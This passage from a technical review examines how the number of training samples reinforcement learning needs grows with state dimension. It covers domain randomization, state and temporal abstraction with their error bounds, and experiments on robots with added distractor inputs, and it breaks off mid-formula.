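Engineers usually rely on domain randomization rather than try to make one simulator exact. Each simulated copy gets slightly different physics, so the policy has to work for all of them. Seo and colleagues varied the robot's mass, its friction, the stiffness of its joint controllers and the delay before an action takes effect, and pushed the robots at random. If the real machine lies within the range of simulated physics, a policy that works across that range should work on the machine too.

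The policy does not observe the randomized physical quantities, so each one acts like an extra hidden variable in the state. Seo and colleagues note that this complicates exploration, lowers sample efficiency and can push humanoid training back to many hours. For the stair-climbing experiment with FlashSAC, Kim and colleagues added a network that estimates the hidden quantities from the robot's recent movements, so that the policy could adapt as the robot walked. The policy trained on steps 32 centimetres deep and up to 23 centimetres high, and the robot then climbed real steps 60 centimetres deep and 15 centimetres high without seeing them.

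Xue and colleagues attribute their policies' success on a real G1 partly to this kind of randomization. But randomization varies only the effects that the simulator already includes. If a simulator treats a robot's links as perfectly rigid, for example, randomizing mass or friction will not make them bend.

A project may use physical samples even if its policy works on the robot without further training there. Seo and colleagues describe the usual routine as a cycle in which engineers train a policy, run it on the robot, find a mismatch, fix the simulator and train again. The engineers learn from these physical trials but the program does not, and published sample counts leave the trials out. Fast training shortens each round of the cycle, which may be its most practical benefit.

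#### Systems without a good simulator

Walking robots suit this approach well. They consist of rigid parts with known masses, and manufacturers sell many identical copies, so one simulator serves them all. Cloth, food and other soft materials are harder to simulate, because their shape takes many numbers to describe and their contacts are complicated. Accurate simulations of them run slowly, which removes much of the advantage of collecting samples in simulation.

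Simulating a system that includes people also requires a model of how they behave. A simulator for car following, for example, needs a model of how other drivers react, which the equations of motion do not provide. Engineers know the electrical equations of a power grid well, but they are much less certain about demand from homes and factories and about the behaviour of privately owned equipment.

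Other systems, such as the heating in a building, are one of a kind. General simulators of heating in buildings exist, but engineers have to adjust them to each building's insulation, equipment and occupants. Without a good simulator, the samples have to come from the building itself. If its controller makes a decision every five minutes, a year of operation yields about 105,000 samples. At that rate, the 50 million steps that FlashSAC used for each task in parallel simulation would take about 475 years.

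## The view that the state space should be made smaller before learning

A building that yields 105,000 samples a year cannot supply 50 million, but its controller may not need every quantity that the sensors measure. If a learner can treat many states as one, the number of states S falls, and so does every bound that grows with S. The car that tracks two cars ahead has five state quantities (three speeds and two gaps), which give 3.2 million states at 20 cells per quantity. If the engineer keeps only the gap to the car directly ahead and its relative speed, 400 states remain, and a bound proportional to S falls 8,000-fold. With five throttle and brake settings, 100 steps per episode and a permitted error of a tenth of the largest return, the worst-case formula gives about 15 months of driving instead of about 10,000 years.

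Shrinking the state space saves samples only if the dropped quantities do not matter. Supporters of abstraction expect most tasks to depend on few quantities. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people plan with compact mental models and lose little by it. He argues that a learner with suitable abstractions can act optimally in a very large class of environments, including some in which the next observation depends on the whole history. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says a good abstraction should be easy to find, make learning faster and still allow near-optimal policies.

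### From states to abstract states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s). States that share an abstract state form a group. In the car example, φ discards the second car ahead and replaces two speeds with their difference, so each of the 400 abstract states stands for 8,000 states on average.

The groups define a smaller Markov decision process. Its actions are the same, and its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the states in each group:

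$$R_\phi(\bar{s},a)=\sum_{s\in \bar{s}} w(s)\,R(s,a), \qquad T_\phi(\bar{s}'\mid \bar{s},a)=\sum_{s\in \bar{s}} w(s)\sum_{s'\in \bar{s}'}T(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here s̄ is a group, and the weights w(s) add up to 1 within each group. Solving this smaller problem gives a policy π<sub>φ</sub> with one action per group. To use it on the real system, the controller measures the state s, computes φ(s) and takes the action π<sub>φ</sub>(φ(s)).

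A group, like a grid cell, is usually not a proper state, so the averages are wrong for many of its members. The weights in these averages also depend on how often the system visits each state, which changes as the policy improves. Abel argues that an inaccurate model of this kind can still lead to a good policy.

The car's abstraction can even be exact. Suppose each action is an acceleration a, and let g be the gap and v the relative speed, meaning the speed of the car ahead minus the controlled car's own. After a step of length Δt,

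$$g' = g + v\,\Delta t, \qquad v' = v + (a_{\text{ahead}} - a)\,\Delta t.$$

If the reward depends only on g and v, and the acceleration of the car ahead is random and unrelated to the other quantities, then the controller can safely ignore the dropped quantities.

Neither condition holds in real traffic. A gap of 20 metres takes 2 seconds to cover at 10 metres a second but 0.7 seconds at 30, so a sensible reward depends on the car's own speed. Including that speed in the abstract state raises the number of abstract states to 8,000 and cuts the saving from 8,000-fold to 400-fold. The second car ahead matters too, because when it brakes, the car behind it usually brakes a moment later.

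### Which states can share a group

Li and colleagues classified abstractions by what the states in a group must have in common, and Abel builds on their list. The table lists the conditions from strictest to loosest. An action's value is the total future reward after taking it.

| States in a group must have the same | Does solving the abstract problem always give a best policy? |
|---|---|
| Expected reward, and probability of moving to each group, for every action | Yes |
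| Action values under every policy | Yes |
| Action values when the controller then follows the best policy | Yes |
| Best action, and value of that action | Yes |
| Best action | No |

Any grouping of states that meets one condition also meets every looser condition, so looser conditions allow fewer groups. With five throttle and brake settings, grouping states by best action alone never needs more than five groups, however many quantities the state contains.

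The loosest condition, which groups states by their best action, can fail because it ignores how good the states are. Suppose a car must choose between two lanes, and in either lane the best action afterwards is to hold its speed. The left lane leads to a clear road worth 10 points. The right lane leads to a queue worth nothing, but entering it gives one point immediately. This condition merges the two lanes. With equal weights, the abstract model assigns both a value of 5, so the controller chooses the right lane for the extra point and earns 1 point instead of 10. A policy with one action per group could still be optimal here if the lane were chosen using the true values instead of the averaged ones.

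The strictest condition is the most practical in one respect, because a learner can check it from observed rewards and transitions. The others require knowing action values, which are most of what the learner is trying to find out. Abel shows how much this matters by pointing out that any two of his three requirements are trivial to meet together. Leaving the states ungrouped is easy and loses nothing, but it doesn't speed up learning. Merging all states and actions into one is easy and makes learning instant, but the resulting policy is useless. Grouping states by best action gives a tiny state space with no loss, but it requires solving the whole problem first.

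### What approximate grouping can cost

On a physical machine, two states almost never have exactly the same action values. Approximate abstractions therefore allow small differences. In the version that Abel studies most closely, two states can share a group if, for every action, their values under the best policy differ by at most ε. The policy from the abstract problem then satisfies

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

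in every state s, where R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, R<sub>max</sub> is 1, and the bound follows from a short argument.

Let D be the largest difference between an action's true value and its value in the abstract model. Averaging over a group introduces an error of at most ε. The abstract model's values for the next state are also off by at most D, which discounting reduces to at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

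The controller picks the action with the highest value in the abstract model. At worst, that value is too high by D and the value of the truly best action is too low by D, so a single decision loses at most 2D = 2ε/(1 − γ). The controller may lose this much at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is the bound.

The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) make the condition for grouping states very strict. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100 and the bound is 20,000ε. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points requires ε = 0.00025, so states can share a group only if their action values agree to within 0.00025 on a scale from 0 to 100. That scale contains 400,000 intervals of this width for each action, and the two-joint arm has only 160,000 states, so almost no states might qualify for grouping. Above ε = 0.005, the bound exceeds the largest possible return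 and guarantees nothing.

Abel also gives a bound for states with similar rewards and dynamics. The rewards may differ by ε<sub>R</sub>, and the probabilities of moving to any one group by ε<sub>T</sub>. In the form corrected by Taïga and colleagues, the loss is at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{2\varepsilon_R+2\gamma\,\varepsilon_T\,(S_\phi-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where S<sub>φ</sub> is the number of groups. The number of groups appears because small errors in many probabilities can add up. For the car with 400 groups, γ = 0.99 and no error in the rewards, a guaranteed loss of at most 5 points requires the probabilities to match to within 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

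These bounds cover the worst case, and typical losses can be far smaller. Abel computed the true action values for three small simulated tasks and then merged states greedily. In Taxi, a grid task about collecting and delivering passengers, values of ε between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering the return. Above 0.025, returns fell sharply, probably because merging had erased information needed to complete a delivery. In a randomly generated task with 100 states, no two states had identical action values, so ε = 0 merged nothing, and larger values lowered the return gradually.

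Finding the smallest approximate grouping is a hard computing problem (NP-hard). Similarity does not carry over from pair to pair, so states 1 and 3 may differ by more than ε even if both are within ε of state 2. Abel avoids this by dividing the range of action values into intervals of width d and merging states whose values fall in the same interval for every action. A program can find this grouping by checking each pair of states once, and the bound on lost value is the same with d in place of ε. This grouping has at most 2<sup>A</sup> times as many groups as the smallest possible one, where A is the number of actions. For the car with five settings, that factor is 32.

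### Finite models with a guaranteed error

Engineers who design safety-critical controllers usually group states by position instead of value. They divide a continuous state space into cells, build a finite Markov decision process (a "finite abstraction") on the cells, and prove a bound on how far it can deviate from the real system.

A finite model also makes it possible to check complicated requirements. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "reach the exit within 100 steps and never touch the barrier". A program can translate many such statements into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks progress towards meeting the requirement. Combining the automaton with the finite model gives a larger Markov decision process. If the reward is 1 for completing the requirement and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected return is the probability that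 it meets the requirement.

Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction without ever building the finite model. The learner acts on the real system but observes only the cell that the state is in, represented by one point, and the automaton supplies the reward. An ordinary algorithm for finite problems, such as Q-learning, then learns a value for each pair of cell and action. For any policy, the probability of success on the real system differs from that on the finite model by at most

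$$e = H\,c\,L_t\,v,$$

where H is the number of steps, c is the diameter of a cell, L<sub>t</sub> limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state, and v is the volume of the region that the requirement concerns. An engineer can choose e first and then calculate how small the cells must be. If the learning algorithm converges, its policy is within 2e of the best possible probability of success.

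The learner does not need the system's equations, but the engineer must know an upper limit on L<sub>t</sub>. For a linear system with normally distributed noise, L<sub>t</sub> is inversely proportional to the size of the noise. Halving the noise therefore halves the permitted cell size, and the guarantee does not cover a system without noise.

Lavaei and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with one state variable each. In one, a heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps. In the other, a traffic light had to keep the number of vehicles on a stretch of road below 20. The table gives the error bound e and the probability of success that Q-learning estimated after a million episodes. The highest achievable probability of success on the finite model was about 0.975 for the room and 0.9995 for the road.

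| Cell size | Room: error bound | Room: learned | Road: error bound | Road: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.247 | 0.970 | 0.016 | 0.986 |
| 0.05 | 1.234 | 0.954 | 0.080 | 0.9993 |
| 0.2 | 4.936 | 0.973 | 0.319 | 0.9999 |

An error bound above 1 gives no information, because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. In the room example, only a fine grid therefore gives a useful guarantee, even though the coarse grids gave similar results in practice. In the road example, the finest grid had the best guarantee but the worst learned policy, because the same million episodes had to cover more cells.

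Skipping the finite model saves a lot of computation. At a cell size of 0.01, the room has 200 cells and 10 heater settings. A complete model would need 200 × 10 × 200 = 400,000 transition probabilities, each calculated by integration, while the learner stores only 2,000 values.

#### Why the grid still grows exponentially

Learning without a model removes one factor of the number of cells from the sample requirement, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the state dimension. Under the formula for e, the number of cells grows faster than in the simple grids with 20 cells per quantity, because the cells must also shrink as quantities are added.

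Suppose an engineer treats several separate rooms as one system and wants to keep the error bound at 0.247. Each extra room doubles the volume v and increases L<sub>t</sub>. A cell's diameter is measured along its diagonal, so its sides must be even shorter. One room needs 200 cells, two need 1.3 million, and three need 72 billion.

Lavaei and colleagues also trained a controller for a simulated BMW 320i with seven state quantities, which had to steer around an accident on a two-lane highway. They replaced the grid with deep deterministic policy gradient, which represents the policy and its values with neural networks. It learned the manoeuvre in under 5,000 episodes when the reward included partial credit for progress through the automaton, but had no success in 10,000 episodes without that credit. The method has no proof of convergence, so the guarantee from the two small examples does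 not extend to the car.

#### Bounding the true values from both sides

Systems without noise need a different guarantee. *How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) addresses a common mistake in grid methods, which is to calculate where the centre of a cell goes and assume that the whole cell goes there. Its method instead lists every cell that some point of the starting cell could reach, assuming known equations and Lipschitz dynamics and rewards.

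Since the finite model no longer has a single next cell, the program learns two tables of action values. The pessimistic table uses the lowest reward in the cell, <u>r</u>, and the worst reachable next cell:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\underline{r}(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a').$$

The optimistic table uses the highest reward and the best reachable next cell. The true value always lies between the values in the two tables, so an engineer can see how much accuracy is lost to the grid and make the cells smaller until the difference is acceptable. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud tested the method on two systems with two state variables each: a weak car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system. A policy from either table controlled both systems.

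The number of cells also grows exponentially with dimension, as does the number of possible next cells for each action. If the reachable region spans three cells along each axis, an action has 9 possible next cells with two state variables and 531,441 with twelve.

### One small model for each part

Engineers who build finite abstractions can limit this growth, but only for systems that consist of many parts. They build a separate finite model for each part and prove that the combined models still approximate the whole system. The number of cells they must list is then the sum of the parts' cell counts rather than the product.

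Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems*, applied this to a simulated ring of 1,000 rooms, each with its own heater and exchanging heat with its two neighbours. Dividing a two-degree range into cells of 0.005 °C gives 400 cells per room, or 400,000 in all. A single grid for the whole building would have 400<sup>1,000</sup> cells, a number with 2,603 digits. With a probability of at least 98 per cent, all 1,000 room models simultaneously stay within 0.5 °C of the rooms' true temperatures for 100 steps. A controller that holds the models between 19.5 and 20.5 °C therefore keeps the real rooms between 19 and 21 °C with at least that probability.

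The proof depends on how errors travel between rooms. Let x be the difference between a room's real temperature and its temperature in the model. After one step, the expected value of x<sup>2</sup> is at most the largest of three numbers:

- 0.99 times its present value
- 0.91 times the larger of the two neighbours' values
- a term of 0.00019 that comes from the size of the cells

An error that passes from room to room around the ring therefore shrinks at each link. Control theorists call this a small-gain condition. Because the bound uses the largest term instead of the sum of all the terms, the guarantee is the same for 10 rooms as for 1,000. An earlier method added up the errors of the parts, so its guarantee weakened as the network grew.

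Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani also combined the approach with reducing the dimension of each subsystem. They simplified a network of 20 nonlinear subsystems from 100 state variables in total to 20, then built a finite model of each simplified subsystem.

The method requires that two copies of each part, started in different states and given the same inputs, become more alike over time. A heated room behaves this way naturally, but a pole balanced upright does so only if a controller already stabilises it. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (2019) relaxes this requirement for networks in which some parts cannot be stabilised on their own, and *Compositional Construction of Finite MDPs for Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (2020) extends the approach to continuous-time systems.

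Some exponential growth remains, because each part's model must cover the inputs it receives from its neighbours. A room with two neighbours has up to 400<sup>3</sup>, or 64 million, combinations of temperatures for each heater setting, although the heat flow depends only on the sum of the neighbours' temperatures, which greatly reduces the number. A small-gain condition also suits buildings better than robots, whose rigid links leave no obvious place to divide the system. These compositional methods start from known equations, so they directly reduce computation, and a learner would have to collect samples for each part to get the same benefit.

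### Actions that last many steps

Abstraction can also shorten the sequence of decisions by using options, which are actions that last for several steps. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Change to the left lane" is an option for a car. It can start when the left lane is free, it steers until the car has crossed over, and it stops when the car is centred in the new lane. A controller that chooses options makes one decision where it would otherwise make a hundred or more.

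Options can make unfamiliar states much easier to reach. Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor of 100 cells and moves forward or back at random, as a learner might before it has found any reward. It takes on average 99<sup>2</sup> = 9,801 steps to reach the other end, compared with 99 steps for an option that drives straight there.

Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They draw the state space as a graph, with a line between any two states that are one action apart, and consider a learner that moves through it at random. The cover time is the expected number of steps until the learner has visited every state. For n states, it is at most about

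$$\frac{n^2\ln n}{\lambda_2},$$

where λ<sub>2</sub> is a number calculated from the graph that measures how well connected it is. Bottlenecks, such as narrow doorways between rooms, make λ<sub>2</sub> small and the bound large. Adding an option is like drawing a new line between two distant states, which can raise λ<sub>2</sub>.

To choose where to draw that line, the algorithm calculates the graph's Fiedler vector, which gives each state a number such that neighbouring states get similar numbers. It then finds the states with the highest and lowest numbers, which are far apart in the graph, and adds one option in each direction between them. It repeats this process on the new graph. The algorithm raises λ<sub>2</sub> instead of minimising the cover time directly because minimising the cover time is a very hard problem, and because a badly placed line can make the cover time longer.

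The table gives their results for two small grid worlds with eight added options. Eigenoptions come from an earlier method that uses several vectors of the original graph at once instead of updating the graph after adding each option.

| Options added | Cover time, 9 × 9 grid | Cover time, four connected rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 460.5 | 1,094.8 |
| Eigenoptions | 261.5 | 695.9 |
| Covering options | 258.6 | 672.0 |

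Covering options cut the cover time by 44 per cent on the grid and 39 per cent in the four rooms. The bound is a poor estimate of the actual cover time. For the 9 × 9 grid without options, it gives about 240,000 steps, over 500 times the measured figure.

The reductions in the table would also be smaller on a real machine. The graph counts an option as a single step, but a robot following one still passes through every state on the way, and each of those steps is a sample. The algorithm also needs the graph, which the engineer must supply or the learner must build from its own data. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) adds that covering options are found only one pair at a time, so a learner that discovers them as it goes has to update its representation of the environment before finding each new pair.

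Abel combines options with state abstraction by tying each option to one group of states. The option can start anywhere in its group and stops when the system leaves it. In a building where each room is a group, the options would be different ways of leaving a room. Suppose every group has at least one option that, from any state in the group, is within ε of the value of following the best policy until the system leaves. Then some policy that chooses one option per group loses at most

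$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, keeping the loss to at most 5 points now allows ε = 0.05, 200 times looser than the requirement for grouping states without options. This is mainly because the option's policy still responds to the full state inside the group, so the controller discards detail only when it chooses between options. The guarantee applies to the best available choice of options, which a learner still has to find. The learner also has to learn the options' policies, and inside each group that is an ordinary control problem with the full number of state quantities.

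## Whether measured sample counts rise with state dimension

Worst-case bounds do not describe any particular machine, so testing the four views means training controllers for systems of different sizes and counting the samples. Nie, Du and Zhao (2024) write as if researchers had already done this, stating in *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* that "empirical evidence establishes a polynomial relationship" between the number of samples a cyber-physical system needs and the size of its state space.

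### Where the polynomial claim comes from

Nie and colleagues cite only Abel's thesis on abstraction for the claim. Abel discusses polynomial sample counts, but as a guarantee that theorists prove about algorithms. He counts the steps on which a learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. An algorithm is "PAC-MDP" (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, with high probability, this count stays below some polynomial in the number of states S and the other parameters.

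Such a bound gives only the maximum number of mistakes. An algorithm that made a thousand mistakes on every problem would satisfy it, and so would one whose mistakes grew as the cube of S. Establishing an empirical relationship requires running the same algorithm on problems of several sizes and comparing the counts.

Abel also ran several algorithms 100 times each on a small simulated grid world. R-max and delayed Q-learning, which both have the PAC-MDP guarantee, acted almost perfectly after about ten episodes, while ordinary Q-learning took longer. This experiment compares the algorithms at only one state-space size. Another experiment enlarges the state space, but it measures the computing time needed to plan with a known model, which uses no samples.

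The claim therefore rests on a theoretical guarantee and small test problems, not on measurements from a physical system. Even if measured sample counts grew polynomially in S, they would grow exponentially in the state dimension d.

Nie and colleagues also write that exploring high-dimensional state spaces takes a lot of resources, citing a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues on verifying cyber-physical systems. Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, which is a different task from learning to control it. The experiments by Nie and colleagues compare ways of grouping states in three driving simulations and do not test how sample counts change with the size of the state space.

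### Comparing different robots

Training the same algorithm on several robots gives more direct evidence. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, on four simulated robots. They trained each algorithm for 30,000 episodes on each robot and repeated every run with five random seeds.

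| Task | Observed quantities | Action quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 5 | 1 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 18 | 6 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 78 | 12 |
| Humanoid, walking | 67 | 21 |

The four-legged robot learned the walking task faster than the two-legged walker with both algorithms, even though it has 60 more observed quantities and twice as many action quantities. If the number of samples grew in proportion to the number of grid cells, with 20 cells per quantity, it would have needed 20<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>78</sup>, times as many samples as the walker. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute its faster learning to its stability. A four-legged body stays up through many clumsy actions, while a two-legged walker easily falls over, and a walker that keeps falling collects little data about walking.

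They also conclude that dimension matters, because the pole on a cart took far fewer episodes than the humanoid. However, the two systems differ in almost every respect, including balance, number of motors and contact with the ground, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in episodes comes from having 67 observed quantities instead of 5.

#### An arm with two to six joints

A cleaner test uses the same robot and changes only how many of its joints the program controls. Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019) did this in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?* with a simulated UR5, a commercial arm with six joints. The program had to move the arm's hand to within 10 centimetres of a random target. It received the angle, speed and acceleration of each controlled joint, plus six numbers about the target, so the observed quantities rose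 from 12 with two joints to 24 with six.

Lewis and colleagues trained each version for 20,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, or up to 2 million samples, and repeated this five times. They tested the policy on 100 targets after every 100 episodes. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm that newer ones have since surpassed.

The program learned the task well with two joints (12 observed quantities). With three to six joints (15 to 24 observed quantities), it never hit more than half of the targets, and its final success rate was about the same in all four versions.

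The arm's geometry explains this pattern better than the state dimension does. The two joints at the base move the hand in roughly perpendicular directions, so a simple policy is enough. Adding a third joint requires coordinated movement. The last three joints mainly turn the hand, so they add dimensions to the state but barely change the set of points the hand can reach. Because the task scored only the hand's position, these joints hardly changed the problem.

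The placement of the targets affected learning far more than the number of joints did. When Lewis and colleagues placed every target in a box half a metre in front of the base, the arm reached nearly 100 per cent success within 1,000 episodes in all five runs with three joints and in four of the five with six. That is at most 100,000 samples, or 33 minutes of motion at 50 steps a second. With targets in a box around the base, success fell to about 20 per cent for both arms, and the three-joint arm had not learned the task after 2 million samples.

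Learning with six joints took longer than with three to reach the same poor level of performance. Lewis and colleagues see this as some support for the common belief that reinforcement learning scales badly with dimension, but the effect was small compared with that of the target region.

### Adding variables that do not matter

Another way to raise the dimension is to add distractor variables to the program's observations without changing the robot. The task and the best policy stay the same, so any slowdown comes from the extra inputs.

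Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added variables to the state that were random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Both algorithms still reached their best performance on the cart, the walker and the four-legged robot, though the added variables slowed learning slightly on the walker.

#### When almost every input is noise

The damage is much greater when most of the inputs are noise. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Grooten, Sokar and colleagues added noise variables to four simulated robots until they made up between 80 and 99 per cent of the inputs. At 99 per cent, the number of inputs rose from 11 to 1,100 for a one-legged hopper and from 376 to 37,600 for a humanoid. They trained SAC and TD3, two off-policy algorithms from 2018, for a million steps each.

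The ordinary algorithms failed to learn a decent policy for the humanoid when 90 per cent of its 3,760 inputs were noise. On the three smaller robots, they failed at 98 per cent noise, which meant 850 inputs for the cheetah and the walker and 550 for the hopper. The share of noise therefore predicted failure poorly, and the absolute number of inputs, or some other difference between the humanoid and the smaller robots, also mattered.

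Grooten and colleagues then changed only the first layer of the network. Their method starts by removing 80 per cent of the connections from the inputs. Every 1,000 steps, it drops the weakest 5 per cent of the remaining connections and adds the same number at random places. Connections to useful inputs tend to become stronger than connections to noise, so they are more likely to survive. On the humanoid with 90 per cent noise, this raised the return of TD3 from 817 to 4,968, about the level that the ordinary algorithms reach without noise. The cheetah improved much less at that noise level, from 9,453 to 11,086, because ordinary TD3 could still cope with 170 inputs.

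In these results, ordinary networks fall far short of the learner in the earlier calculation, which can check every choice of relevant variables. The cheetah has 17 relevant inputs. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose 17 inputs is about 53 from 170 inputs and 81 from 850, so that learner would need only about 1.5 times as many samples with 850 inputs. Given a million steps, ordinary SAC and TD3 learned the task with 170 inputs but failed it with 850.

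The sparse network also struggled with the humanoid at the highest noise levels. When Grooten and colleagues drew the noise from the same distributions as the real measurements, both kinds of network did worse, although the sparse one still did better than the other.

#### Forty distractors on twelve tasks

In the broadest of these tests, *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) added 40 distractor variables to each of 12 simulated tasks, including walking, hopping, swimming and reaching. The two-joint reacher has four physical state variables, so distractors outnumbered them ten to one.

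Half of the distractors were random numbers that varied around a fixed offset and did not depend on the robot's actions. The other half were fixed linear combinations of those actions. These are harder to dismiss because they change with what the robot does, although they affect neither the reward nor the robot's next state.

Senapati and Hanna trained SAC and TD3 for 1 million steps and PPO for 3 million, with ten random seeds. They compared each with an "oracle", the same algorithm without the distractors. Averaged over the 12 tasks, all three algorithms did clearly worse than their oracles.

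They then added a mask to the network's input. Each input s<sub>i</sub> gets one adjustable number φ<sub>i</sub>, and the network receives

$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{s_i}{1+e^{-\varphi_i}}$$

instead of s<sub>i</sub>. A very negative φ<sub>i</sub> switches the input off, and a very positive one leaves it unchanged. All the φ<sub>i</sub> start at zero, so every input starts at half strength, and ordinary training adjusts them along with the network's other weights. With this mask, all three algorithms came close to the oracle.

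On a reaching task, all but two of the mask's values ended near 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, the values stayed in between, but the relevant inputs still had higher values than the distractors. The mask worked when Senapati and Hanna trained it using either the policy's errors or the critic's. When they used both at once, the values became useless and returns fell almost to zero.

Senapati and Hanna tested the SAC and TD3 policies with newly drawn offsets and combinations that had not appeared in training. Some policies may have learned to rely on the old offsets, so part of the loss could be a failure to generalise to new distractors, which more training on the old ones would not necessarily fix.

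#### Why distractors slow training even with unlimited data

Each irrelevant input has weights that the program must fit from noisy data, and errors in those weights add to its prediction error. More data shrink this error, but Senapati and Hanna show that a second problem, caused by how gradient descent moves towards the answer, remains even with unlimited data.

They use a simple prediction task. The program must predict Y = mX + c, where X is a relevant input with an average of zero and a variance of one. It also receives a distractor D, a random number between 0 and 1 that has no effect on Y. Its prediction is w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>X + w<sub>2</sub>D, so the right answer is w<sub>0</sub> = c, w<sub>1</sub> = m and w<sub>2</sub> = 0. With unlimited data, every step of gradient descent changes the two weights that concern the constant c as follows:

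$$w_0 \leftarrow w_0-\alpha\left[(w_0-c)+\tfrac12 w_2\right],\qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2-\alpha\left[\tfrac12(w_0-c)+\tfrac13 w_2\right].$$

Here α is the step size, ½ is the average of D, and ⅓ is the average of D². Without the distractor, the second rule and the term ½w<sub>2</sub> disappear, and the gap between w<sub>0</sub> and c shrinks by the same fraction at every step. With α = 0.01, the gap falls to 1 per cent of its starting size in about 460 steps.

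With the distractor, the same reduction takes about 4,700 steps if w<sub>2</sub> starts at zero. Because D is positive on average, raising w<sub>2</sub> also raises the prediction, so gradient descent uses both weights to account for c. Together they soon make the prediction roughly right on average. The remaining error is then small, and so are the corrections, so the program takes a long time to shift the contribution from w<sub>2</sub> back to w<sub>0</sub>.

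The mask speeds up learning because the program can suppress the distractor by lowering its mask value as well as its weight. In a simulation of the prediction task with 50 random starts, the masked version reached the right answer faster than the unmasked version. Senapati and Hanna also tested a small control problem with one state quantity and 20 distractors, where they could compute the true action values. The masked network estimated these values more accurately in most of the 20 states they checked.

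The equations also suggest why the noise in the experiment by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did so little harm. If D averaged zero, the terms containing ½ would vanish and w<sub>0</sub> would approach c at full speed. The variables that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added did average zero, whereas those that Senapati and Hanna added had random offsets or followed the robot's actions. The kind of distractor may therefore matter as much as the number.

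### Adding inputs that help

More inputs can also speed up learning. In *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Ota, Oiki and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network to predict the robot's next observation and gave the learning algorithm 240 of that network's internal features along with the original observation. This increased the number of inputs for a walker from 17 to 257.

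The table gives the highest average returns over five random seeds. Higher is better, but returns are not comparable between tasks.

| Task | Observed quantities | PPO | TD3 | SAC | SAC with 240 added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 1,754 | 3,613 | 3,317 | 3,512 |
| Walker | 17 | 3,017 | 4,516 | 3,402 | 5,237 |
| Cheetah | 17 | 2,860 | 13,320 | 14,116 | 16,964 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 652 | 345 | 6,093 | 9,561 |

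The added features raised SAC's return on all four tasks, including by 57 per cent on the humanoid. They also helped TD3 on the walker and cheetah, but not on the hopper or humanoid.

Ota and colleagues checked that the benefit did not come from size alone. When they trained the same feature network on the reward signal, without having it predict the next observation, performance on a four-legged "ant" robot fell sharply. Giving ordinary SAC the same total number of weights helped a little, but less than the features did. On the cheetah, performance generally improved and then levelled off as they increased the number of added features from 32 to 1,024.

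When Ota and colleagues used an earlier method to compress the observation into a third as many numbers, the return on the walker fell from 3,402 to 667. They suggest that the observations in these tasks contain little redundancy to remove. The earlier method also did badly when it produced as many features as their own method did.

This does not contradict the experiments with distractors, because the added features depend entirely on the original observation and action. The walker's physical state keeps the same dimension, and the features only re-express it so that the next state is easy to predict. The number of inputs is therefore a poor substitute for the state dimension d. The method also makes training more demanding, and *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) notes that the method's gains come with considerably greater complexity.

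### An exponent measured on robot arms

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, July 2026) measures how the sample count for analyzing a finished controller, rather than learning one, grows with state dimension. It compares otherwise similar arms with two, three and four links, which have four, six and eight state variables.

Each arm follows a set path under a fixed controller, but its starting state is uncertain. To certify that the arm is safe, an engineer needs its reachable set, meaning all the states it could be in at a given time. Liu and colleagues estimated this set by drawing N starting states, simulating the arm from each, and recording where it ended up. They measured the error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either the true or the estimated set to the nearest point in the other. Missing a single corner of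 the reachable set therefore makes the error large.

They also proved that, in the worst case, any method based on independent random samples needs a number that grows as

$$\left(\frac{e^{LT}}{r}\right)^{d},$$

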